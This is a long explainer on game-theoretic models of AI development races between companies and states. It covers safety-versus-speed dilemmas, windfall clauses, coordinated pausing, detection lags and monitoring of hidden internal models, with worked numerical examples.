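Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win but can still lose. A parameter called *decisiveness* sets how much a higher score improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6, and practically always when it is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because cutting safety then raises a state's chance of winning by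 more.

Luck also affects whether making capabilities public increases the danger. In one example with high enmity, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when decisiveness is above about 6. Rivals who know they are close have the most to gain from cutting safety when a tiny lead settles the race, but the most reason to stop cutting it when luck can outweigh a small lead. Keeping capabilities secret is therefore good advice only when small leads decide the race.

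Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the US later spent 0.4 percent of its annual output on the project. But the war could explain the secrecy and haste just as well, so the case is only weak evidence for the model.

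Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, consider when a state that is behind would use a risky technology before learning to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state is not very capable, it waits unless it catches up with the leader.

The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. A cautious state then still bears the full loss of speed but controls only part of the risk. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this can halve the safety level that uninformed states choose if both states contribute equally to safety and enmity is 1.

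### Does unsafe development spread?

In the models so far, each side chooses its safety level once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide the race into *W* steps and let developers copy whoever is more successful. A developer that plays SAFE pays a cost *c* in each round and moves forward one step. A developer that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. In each round the two competitors share a benefit *b*, such as sales, in proportion to their speed. Without outside monitoring, each earns the following in a round:

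| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **UNSAFE** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

If *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, these are the payoffs per round in the race experiment described earlier.

The first to complete all the steps also wins a final prize *B*, which the two share if they finish together. However, a developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. Two SAFE developers take *W* rounds, so the prize adds *B*/(2*W*) to each one's average earnings per round. UNSAFE developers finish in *W*/*s* rounds, which makes the same prize worth *s* times as much per round. With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps and a 60 percent risk of disaster, the average earnings per round are:

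| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma.

To find out when UNSAFE play conflicts with the developers' shared interest, we can ignore the small income from each round. Two SAFE developers do better than two UNSAFE ones if

*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether SAFE spreads is a separate question. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs, tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally try something different. If half of them play SAFE, a SAFE developer meets each kind of rival equally often. It shares the prize with other SAFE developers and wins nothing against UNSAFE ones. An UNSAFE developer wins the whole prize from SAFE rivals and shares it with UNSAFE ones, unless a disaster occurs. SAFE developers therefore earn more, and others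 copy them, if

*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*)[*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)], or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Han and colleagues call the range between these two limits the dilemma zone, where the developers would be better off if all were SAFE but UNSAFE spreads. When *s* = 1.5, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78, matching the limits they report. Counting the income from each round moves the lower limit only to 0.34 and leaves the upper one at 0.78.

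The remedy depends on the level of risk within the zone. Up to a risk of 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67, UNSAFE is the better choice whatever the rival does. Above 0.67 the game is a stag hunt, and a developer confident that its rival will play SAFE does best by playing SAFE too. Copying the winner matters mainly above 0.67, which is important because a race to AGI might happen only once, leaving nobody time to copy.

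More competitors make it more likely that at least one plays UNSAFE and takes the prize. With five teams, the upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94. People may be even less cautious than this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment with the same payoffs in which players often chose UNSAFE even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

At risks below 33 percent, UNSAFE spreads and also earns developers more than SAFE. Han and colleagues call this range the innovation zone and conclude that regulation would do harm there, but their measure of welfare includes only the developers. At a risk of 20 percent, two UNSAFE developers together average 120 a round from the prize, compared with 100 for two SAFE ones, a difference of about 1,300 over the race. A single disaster that harmed outsiders by more than two-thirds of the prize would cancel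 this gain.

### Is a long race safer than a short one?

In a race of 100 steps, the prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per step, far more than the 4 that developers share each round. In a race of a million steps, it is worth only 0.01 per step, so the income from each round determines who does better. In the long race, developers that always play SAFE do better against UNSAFE ones once the risk exceeds 64 percent, compared with 78 percent in the short race.

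In the long race, developers that retaliate do better still. They play SAFE in the first round and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that does better against UNSAFE once the risk exceeds 25 percent. It doesn't help in the short race, where an UNSAFE rival gains half a step in the first round and keeps that lead until it wins. At a risk of 60 percent, UNSAFE therefore takes over in the short race, while the retaliatory strategy can survive in the long one.

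A race is long here if the income along the way outweighs the final prize, however many years it lasts. In the simulations of Han and colleagues, this happens beyond about 10,000 steps. A developer that expects decades of ordinary sales is in a long race, but the race becomes short if the developer comes to believe that the next model will bring permanent dominance, even if nothing else has changed.

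In this example of a long race, two UNSAFE developers earn more than two SAFE ones until the risk reaches 50 percent, but conditional restraint can spread from 25 percent. Because these ranges overlap between 25 and 50 percent, Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. Their conclusion depends on who suffers from a disaster. When a conditional developer switches to UNSAFE after its rival does, it earns the higher income but bears none of the risk. If the disaster also wipes out its earnings, the 25 percent limit rises to 50 percent and the overlap disappears.

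Monitoring also works better in a long race than in a short one. If inspectors catch an UNSAFE developer, it loses its income for that round. This can deter it in a long race, but in a short race it risks losing only 2.4 while expecting to win a prize worth 150 a round. Even losing its income from all later rounds would make no difference. To work in a short race, a penalty must threaten the prize itself or slow the developer down.

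### What can rewards and penalties change?

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues let developers change each other's speed in the short race. A punisher always plays SAFE. If its rival plays UNSAFE, the punisher slows the rival down in the following rounds, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. This slows the punisher down too.

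Suppose punishment slows the punisher and its rival by the same amount. If the punisher gives up its whole speed of 1, it stops and its rival slows from 1.5 to 0.5. Punishers then do better against UNSAFE developers once the risk exceeds about 60 percent, instead of 78 percent. If the punisher can take away 1.5, neither developer can finish, the threshold falls to 33 percent, and the dilemma zone disappears. In ordinary social dilemmas, punishment usually has to hurt the target much more than the punisher. In a race, it can work even when it slows both equally, because stopping a developer from finishing denies it the prize.

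Punishment that harms its target a lot and the punisher little can backfire when the risk is low. It suppresses UNSAFE development even in the innovation zone, where developers would earn more without the punishment. Han and colleagues consider only punishers with good motives, although they acknowledge that a developer might attack a rival's computers just to get ahead.

A rewarder instead speeds up other SAFE developers, for example by lending them staff or sharing knowledge. This helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the rewarder loses. If the recipient gains 3 and the rewarder loses 1.5, rewarders do better against UNSAFE developers once the risk exceeds 44 percent. But a SAFE developer that accepts help without giving any does better than a rewarder, so rewarders stay rare. The population can cycle from SAFE developers to UNSAFE ones, then to rewarders and back to SAFE.

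Han and colleagues prefer rewards when the size of the risk is unknown, because rewards do not suppress UNSAFE development in the innovation zone. They prefer penalties when the risk is clearly high. However, rewards make careful developers faster, which leaves regulators and institutions less time to prepare, and the model does not account for this lost time.

### Would sharing the prize help?

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a promise by developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

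Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, so its safety level is 0.6. Both developers now promise to give half of the prize to causes, and they value money given to those causes 60 percent as much as money they keep. Success is then worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 to the winner and 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 to the loser. The loser now gets 31 percent less than the winner, instead of 50 percent less. The follower therefore has less reason to take risks, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.96. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.77, even though it has promised to give away half of its winnings.

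Developers gain the most from such a clause in the most dangerous races. But a leader that is 0.5 or more ahead already has complete safety in this example, so signing would only reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.8. To stop others from benefiting without signing, Bova and colleagues would make the clause take effect only when every competitor has joined, so a single refusal could block it. The clause also helps little if developers dislike the chosen causes almost as much as a disaster.

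Bova and colleagues argue that the promise is credible because developers who learn more about each other during the race would usually still prefer to keep the clause. This is less reassuring once a developer has won, because it then gets 0.8 by paying and 1 by refusing, and it may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. If its rivals expect it to refuse, losing is as bad for them as before, and the leader has to return to a safety level of 0.6.

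### Would fewer companies be safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

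In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had dropped out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose five firms are equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent whether or not a particular firm takes part. Every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 50 if there isn't one. A firm that drops out has an expected payoff of −60, while one that stays has −60 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 50 = −56. The firm therefore stays, although it would prefer that nobody raced. An executive in this position could sincerely ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

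Limiting each firm's resources, such as its chips, would delay AGI but not always make it safer. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources reduce the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because firms put some of them into safety, but above that number they increase the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and making private firms more careful.

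In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about how the number of competitors affects risk. The danger in that model arises once there are at least two competitors, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If that is right, a merger between two cautious developers would do little good while a reckless one remained in the race.

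The motive for racing matters as well as the number of racers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three motives: impatience, disregard for the risk a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A windfall clause mainly weakens the contest, so it would have little effect on a firm that races only because it is impatient.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

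All these models assume that safety work slows development or takes resources away from it. This assumption is realistic for testing before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. But a scandal can also slow a careless developer or make the public distrust the whole industry. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such effects could lengthen the race but do not model them.

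A smaller speed advantage does not remove the dilemma. If UNSAFE is only 5 percent faster, the zone in the short race still runs from 0.05 to 0.68, because even the slightest lead wins the entire prize. But being first may be worth less than the entire prize. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. It can also make them wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the others' experience.

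The result also depends on how Han and colleagues count the prize. They compare average earnings per round, so winning the same prize in fewer rounds counts as a greater success. This makes sense if the winner can use the time saved to pursue another prize. If there is only one prize, total earnings are a better measure. By that measure, two SAFE developers expect *B*/2 each and two UNSAFE developers expect (1 − *p*)*B*/2 each, so mutual safety is better at any risk above zero. UNSAFE still spreads until the risk reaches 0.67, so the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 0.67 and the innovation zone disappears.

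If luck matters enough that an UNSAFE developer beats a SAFE one 60 percent of the time instead of always, the upper limit falls from 0.67 to 0.18. This supports the conclusion of Emery-Xu and colleagues that decisive races are the dangerous ones.

It also matters who a disaster harms. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it leaves everyone with nothing, while in the main model of Han and colleagues only UNSAFE developers lose their earnings. When Han and colleagues let a disaster wipe out a SAFE rival's earnings too, the short race hardly changed. But that rival had already lost the prize, so it had almost nothing left to lose. A real disaster could also destroy what developers had before the race began.

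Suppose that in a disaster each developer loses any winnings plus an amount equal to the prize, *B*, and that the probability of disaster, *p*, is the same whether one or both play UNSAFE. A developer that abandons safety first expects total earnings of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pB*, compared with *B*/2 if both stay SAFE, so it does better to stay SAFE when the risk is above 25 percent. If the additional loss is nine times the prize, that threshold falls to 5 percent. But once its rival plays UNSAFE, the developer faces the same risk whatever it does, and playing UNSAFE too gives it a chance to share the prize. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore stop a developer from cutting safety first, but gives it no reason to hold back after a rival has done so.

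## When would rivals slow down together?

The United States and China might both prefer that nobody rush to build superintelligence. We can't tell from this alone whether either would hold back, because players in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt have this preference. In a stag hunt, trust would be enough to make them hold back, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs would have to change.

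### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that spends less on reducing risk. The countries choose at the same time and have the same view of the benefits and dangers of AGI, which exactly one of them will build. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to hurry. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on which is greater.

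Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when one game turns into the other. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The model uses *σ* for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When *σ* is low, a state with a small edge over its rival nearly always wins the race.

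Suppose the states are equally capable, *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses then wins 82 percent of the time. The formulas give these average payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Stag hunt |
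| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing dominates |

When *C* is 1, disaster is as far below losing as winning is above it, and a state does better to race whatever its rival does. When *C* is 4, a state should pause if it is at least 31 percent sure that its rival will. When *C* is 10, it should pause even if it is certain that its rival will race.

If *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (here 0.85) and *m* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the stag hunt between equal states begins at

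*C* = *W*(1 − *e*^(−*m*)) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1,

and pausing dominates from

*C* = *sW*(*e*^*m* − 1) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1.

A smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty lowers both limits:

| Conditions | Stag hunt begins at | Pausing dominates from |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |

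Two governments could therefore agree that *C* is 1 and still be playing different games, depending on whether the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize or nothing.

A gap in capability can lead one state to pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, and *C* is 2. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing, so it races even if the leader pauses. The leader still has a 62 percent chance if it pauses, and it prefers this to the extra risk of racing too. The follower wants to join the leader in pausing only when *C* is above about 3.6. Below that, a cautious leader may have to do more than pause to get the follower to pause too.

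However, two states that "pause" in this model keep developing AI carefully until one of them builds a safe superintelligence, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. Under an actual moratorium, neither would win, and each would compare racing with the value it places on the status quo. A state that is losing ground might value the status quo at much less than 0.5.

The states' choices also depend on their beliefs about *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite a declaration about catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023. But a government gives up little by signing a declaration. Beliefs about *W* matter too. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he considers the winner's advantage very large.

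### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

A government that expects superintelligence to make its owner dominant has a reason to race, but its rival then has a reason to stop it by force. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing increases the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. Roussel and colleagues report that Katzke and Futerman conclude that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy and that lack of trust is the main obstacle to it.

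In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) develop the case against racing that two of them made in 2025. A country that starts a race may lose it. The race may also lead to war, partly because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Each side may overestimate its own strength or not know that the other has already hacked its systems. The winner may also lose control of what it has built, in which case no country wins.

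Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme may be impossible, and China and the US both have nuclear weapons. But a government that dismisses superintelligence will also underestimate the danger of losing control. The belief that would persuade it to pause might therefore also persuade it to attack.

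The prize for winning, *W*, may also be smaller than supporters of racing assume. Some analysts expect spies to make any advantage short-lived, and Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If either is right, a pause is easier to sustain.

The case for racing is more persuasive when the rival is careless and won't stop. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced investments of more than $53 billion and a plan for reaching superintelligence.

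Racing against such a rival can reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose, as in the first table, that a state wins 18 percent of the time if it pauses and 50 percent if it races. If it races and wins, it loses control 15 percent of the time, while its careless rival would lose control 40 percent of the time. The risk of disaster is then 33 percent if the state pauses (0.82 × 0.4) and 27.5 percent if it races (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.4). Racing is safer in this example whenever the rival, if it won, would lose control more than about 24 percent of the time. If the rival is as careful as the state, pausing is safer, with a risk of 12 percent instead of 15.

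This calculation assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the state does. If the race frightens the rival into cutting more corners, and its risk rises from 40 to 55 percent, the total risk from racing becomes 35 percent and pausing is safer again. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States might provoke it into racing by doing so first. Alibaba's plan is only weak evidence against this view, since a company's ambitions may differ from its government's.

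### When does a developer stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant what they said, their companies are in a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same thing, since it gains if its rivals pause.

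*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models how such a pause could come about. In the model, two companies each improve their own technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each company's profit grows as its own technology improves and shrinks as its rival's does. Improving the technology risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

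Suppose one company has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for another day. The other company earns its current profit that day either way, so its impatience doesn't affect the choice. Continuing raises its later profits at a proportional rate *a*, but risks losing them all to a disaster, which has hazard rate *λ*. If *V* is the value of stopping now, continuing for a short time *dt* gains *aV dt* and loses *λV dt* on average. The company should therefore stop once *λ* has risen to *a*.

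If both companies are still active at that point, each would prefer to stop if the other did. When they can observe each other instantly, one can safely stop first because it knows the other will see this and no longer have a reason to continue. Continuing together would be worse for both, so the companies don't develop the technology beyond this point in any equilibrium, even without a signed agreement.

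Rivals may still stop later than they would like. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate *a* of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *b* of 0.25. When both advance together, each company's profit grows at only *a* − *b* = 0.25, so both would do best to stop when the hazard reaches 0.25. But if one stopped then, the other would continue alone until the hazard reached 0.5, so both continue until that point. If the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, they stop after 3.2 years instead of 1.8, and the total risk of disaster is 55 percent instead of 26. A monopolist would also stop after 3.2 years in this example, so removing one of the companies would not help.

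### What if it takes time to notice that a rival has stopped?

If a company stops developing its technology and its rival doesn't notice, the rival keeps improving its own, so the risk of disaster continues. If the rival takes long enough to notice, the company may do better by racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is constant at 1 a year, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.25 and the discount rate *r* is 0.1. If both companies stop immediately, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, disaster is certain eventually and each gets 1.18 years' worth. A company that stops while its rival races forever gets only 0.74 years' worth.

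Endless racing is an equilibrium if the average time to detect a stop is longer than (*λ* − *a* + *b*)/(*ra*), which is 15 years in this example. The limit is this long because stopping together is more than eight times as valuable as racing forever, so even a distant prospect of it makes stopping worthwhile. The limit can be much shorter when companies are impatient or the danger is smaller. If the discount rate is 1, the hazard is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1, it is less than five months.

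Slow detection makes endless racing possible but not inevitable. Two companies that each know the other is rational could still both stop at an agreed time, and each would then want to keep the agreement. But if each expects the other to race, neither has a reason to stop, and both continue towards a disaster they foresee.

With faster detection, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but each company would still like the other to stop first, because the company that stops second gains a little technology before it learns that its rival has stopped. Both may therefore keep racing for a while after stopping has become the sensible choice. The gain from stopping second shrinks as detection gets faster, so companies that can detect a stop within days have little reason to hold out for months.

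### How much trust is enough?

So far, each company has known that its rival will respond sensibly. Now suppose that some companies will never stop, and neither company can tell whether its rival is one of them. *Trust* is the probability a company assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh find three levels of trust. When trust is low, both companies race forever in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, willing companies stop immediately in one equilibrium, and nobody ever stops in another. When trust is high, a company is ready to stop first, and two willing companies are less likely to race forever. In the example above, if detection takes two years on average, trust is low below about 9 percent and high above about 17 percent.

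At some levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse before it helps. The table below shows what a company can expect, in years of current profit, from each of four plans when trust is one in twelve. In the second and third columns, a willing rival stops at the agreed moment. In the fourth, it races until it notices that the company has stopped.

| Average time to detect a stop | Stop at the agreed moment | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
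|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When detection takes three years, a company that waits for confirmation races through three dangerous years, so it does slightly better by keeping the agreement. When detection takes one year, the dangerous period is short enough that waiting is the better plan. Both companies would then wait for the other to stop, and the agreement would collapse. Stopping first has a payoff of only 1.07, so neither company does it and both race forever. When detection takes six months, a company that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough to make stopping worthwhile.

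A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that depends on everyone stopping at once, while a larger one would let one side stop first. This matters mainly when trust is very low. If each company thinks there is an even chance that the other is willing to stop, and detection takes a year, the probability that two willing companies race forever is at most about 1.5 percent. The requirements for trust and monitoring are this low because the example assumes an enormous hazard, which makes racing worth very little.

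Monitoring can't completely replace trust, either. Even with instant detection, a company in this example won't stop first if it thinks the chance that its rival will follow is below about 5 percent.

### What if developers can slow down without stopping?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, gives companies more options than *Racing to Ruin* does by letting them change speed at any time, so they can slow down temporarily. It also adds a *safety threshold*, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than a racing company's speed of 1. There is a risk of disaster only while the most capable system is above the threshold, and this risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

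A company's profit is proportional to *e*^(*aA* − *bB*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* its rival's. Suppose both companies are exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they advance with it at speed *g*, their profits grow at a rate *g*(*a* − *b*), and nothing threatens them. Per unit of current yearly profit, this is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

If they race, their profits grow at the faster rate *a* − *b*, but they face the risk of disaster. Let *h* be the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is with the actual, possibly rising risk. Racing is then worth

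1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*).

Pacing together is at least as good as racing together if

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

With *g* = 0.5, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the limit is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, or about a 10 percent annual chance of disaster. If the effective hazard is below this limit, pacing can't last, because either company can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing alone.

If companies can see each other's capabilities, reaching this limit is also enough to make pacing an equilibrium. A company that speeds up gains no lead, because its rival sees this and speeds up too. Both then race, which is no better for either than pacing.

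But racing can remain an equilibrium as well. When both companies slow down, each gives up its own progress but also escapes the harm from its rival's, so the net sacrifice is (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing makes a larger sacrifice, (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 0.3 a year in the example. Slowing down also lowers the risk only if that company is ahead, since the risk depends on the most capable system. There are therefore three regions:

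| Effective hazard in the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 a year | Racing |
| 0.1 to 0.3 a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.3 a year | Pacing |

In the middle region, companies can get stuck in a race they both dislike. With a discount rate of 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.2, pacing is worth 2.5 years of current profit, while racing is worth only 2. But a company can't reach the better outcome by slowing down alone if its rival will race regardless.

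Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.04 and 0.12, because pacing then requires a smaller slowdown. In this model, safety research both raises the level of capability that is safe and makes companies more willing to respect that level.

Companies that are far above the threshold may not want to slow down. They would have to pause until safety caught up, losing growth and facing danger the whole time. In the example with a hazard of 0.2, pausing together is better than racing only if safety can catch up within about 11 months. An agreement that would work today may therefore fail after another year of racing, even if both companies still consider the danger just as great.

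Cooperation between the companies doesn't always make the technology safer. Under some conditions, both can earn more by taking turns running ahead of the threshold than by pacing. Cooperating this way would increase the risk to everyone else.

### How does hiding internal models change this?

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which each company hides a new model from its rival for a fixed time before deploying it. During this time, a company that had promised to pace can race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the company that broke its promise has a lasting lead.

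Companies that would rather pace than race may now cheat anyway. The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the same profit effects, a safety speed of 0.5, a discount rate of 0.5 and a constant hazard above the threshold, it is:

| Hazard rate above the safety threshold | Longest delay that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.10 a year | None |
| 0.12 a year | 3 months |
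| 0.15 a year | 8 months |
| 0.20 a year | 19 months |
| 0.25 a year | 3 years |
| 0.30 a year or more | Any delay |

A hazard of 0.12 is high enough to sustain pacing when every model is visible, but not when companies hide models for six months. In the last row, the danger is so great that a company would rather pace even if its rival could never respond.

Companies could shorten the delay by letting outsiders track their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Earlier discovery always helps in this model because no company suspects that its rival would refuse to stop under any circumstances, so none has a reason to wait for proof before slowing down. In *Racing to Ruin*, where companies can have that suspicion, earlier discovery can make matters worse. Where the suspicion is strong,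 companies may need fast monitoring from the beginning.

In this analysis, hidden models bring neither profit nor danger until a company releases them. A real company can use a hidden model to speed up its own research, which makes cheating more attractive. The model might also cause a disaster before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

### How far do these results carry over to a real race?

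Both models have only two companies. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* for stopping extends to larger groups when all the companies can observe one another instantly, because each company that stops knows that the rest will see it and follow. Distrust is harder to overcome in a larger group. If a company has three rivals and each is independently 90 percent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all three are willing is only 73 percent.

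In the pacing example, the companies also know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that one company believes the effective hazard is 0.2 a year and the other believes it is 0.05. The worried company would be willing to pace, but the other expects to gain by racing, and monitoring won't change its mind. Evidence about the danger might, but a company that doubts the danger has little reason to look for such evidence.

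In these models, a disaster ends both companies' profits, but many possible harms from AI would fall mainly on the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain. A law that made developers pay for such harms could have a similar effect.

The decision to stop also depends on whether the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which the technology already built remains dangerous forever. Stopping then prevents only the additional risk from further progress, so a company stops when *a* is no greater than the yearly increase in the hazard divided by *r* + *λ*. This threshold falls as the existing hazard rises, because a company that already expects disaster has less to lose by adding to the risk. Suppose *a* is 0.1, *r* is 0.1 and the hazard is rising by 0.05 a year. At a hazard of 0.2, the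 company stops, because 0.05/0.3 is about 0.17. At a hazard of 0.7, it continues, because 0.05/0.8 is only about 0.06.

Neither model includes a prize that ends the race. A company that falls behind earns less, but it can always respond, and the threat of that response makes restraint possible. The threat would not deter a company that could gain a decisive strategic advantage through hidden progress before anyone noticed.

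## How fast must ties between rivals change for cooperation to survive?

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can respond to a rival's defection only by racing too. A real developer needs chips, data centres and permits, so if it defects, its suppliers or its government could cut it off. The *coordination topology* of a race is the network of ties that determines who can observe, reward, punish or leave whom.

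### Who can watch or cut off whom?

Suppose A and B, the two companies from the earlier examples, rent computers from the same cloud provider, which buys its chips from a single chip maker. All four operate in one state, which can send inspectors.

| Player | What it can observe about A | What it can withhold from A |
|---|---|---|
| B | Released models, public hiring | Shared research |
| Cloud provider | How much computing A uses | Computers |
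| Chip maker | How many chips the provider orders | Future chips |
| State | Whatever its inspectors may examine | Permits and public contracts |

B has more reason than anyone to watch A, but sees the least of what A does. If A secretly moves its chips from safety work to training, the cloud provider may not notice either, because the chips stay just as busy. Only an inspector could discover the breach, but the inspector can't switch off the computers.

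The response lag therefore depends on how quickly information gets from whoever sees a breach to whoever can punish it. Suppose an inspector takes three months to find the breach, the government takes six more to choose a penalty, and chips already on order keep A supplied for another two. The lag is then 11 months. With the usual payoffs and an effective discount rate of 1 per year, cooperation survives a lag of at most 8.3 months, so A does better by defecting. A contract that lets the cloud provider suspend A as soon as the inspector reports a breach would cut the lag to about three months, and A would do better by keeping its promise.

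### Cooperation on a fixed network

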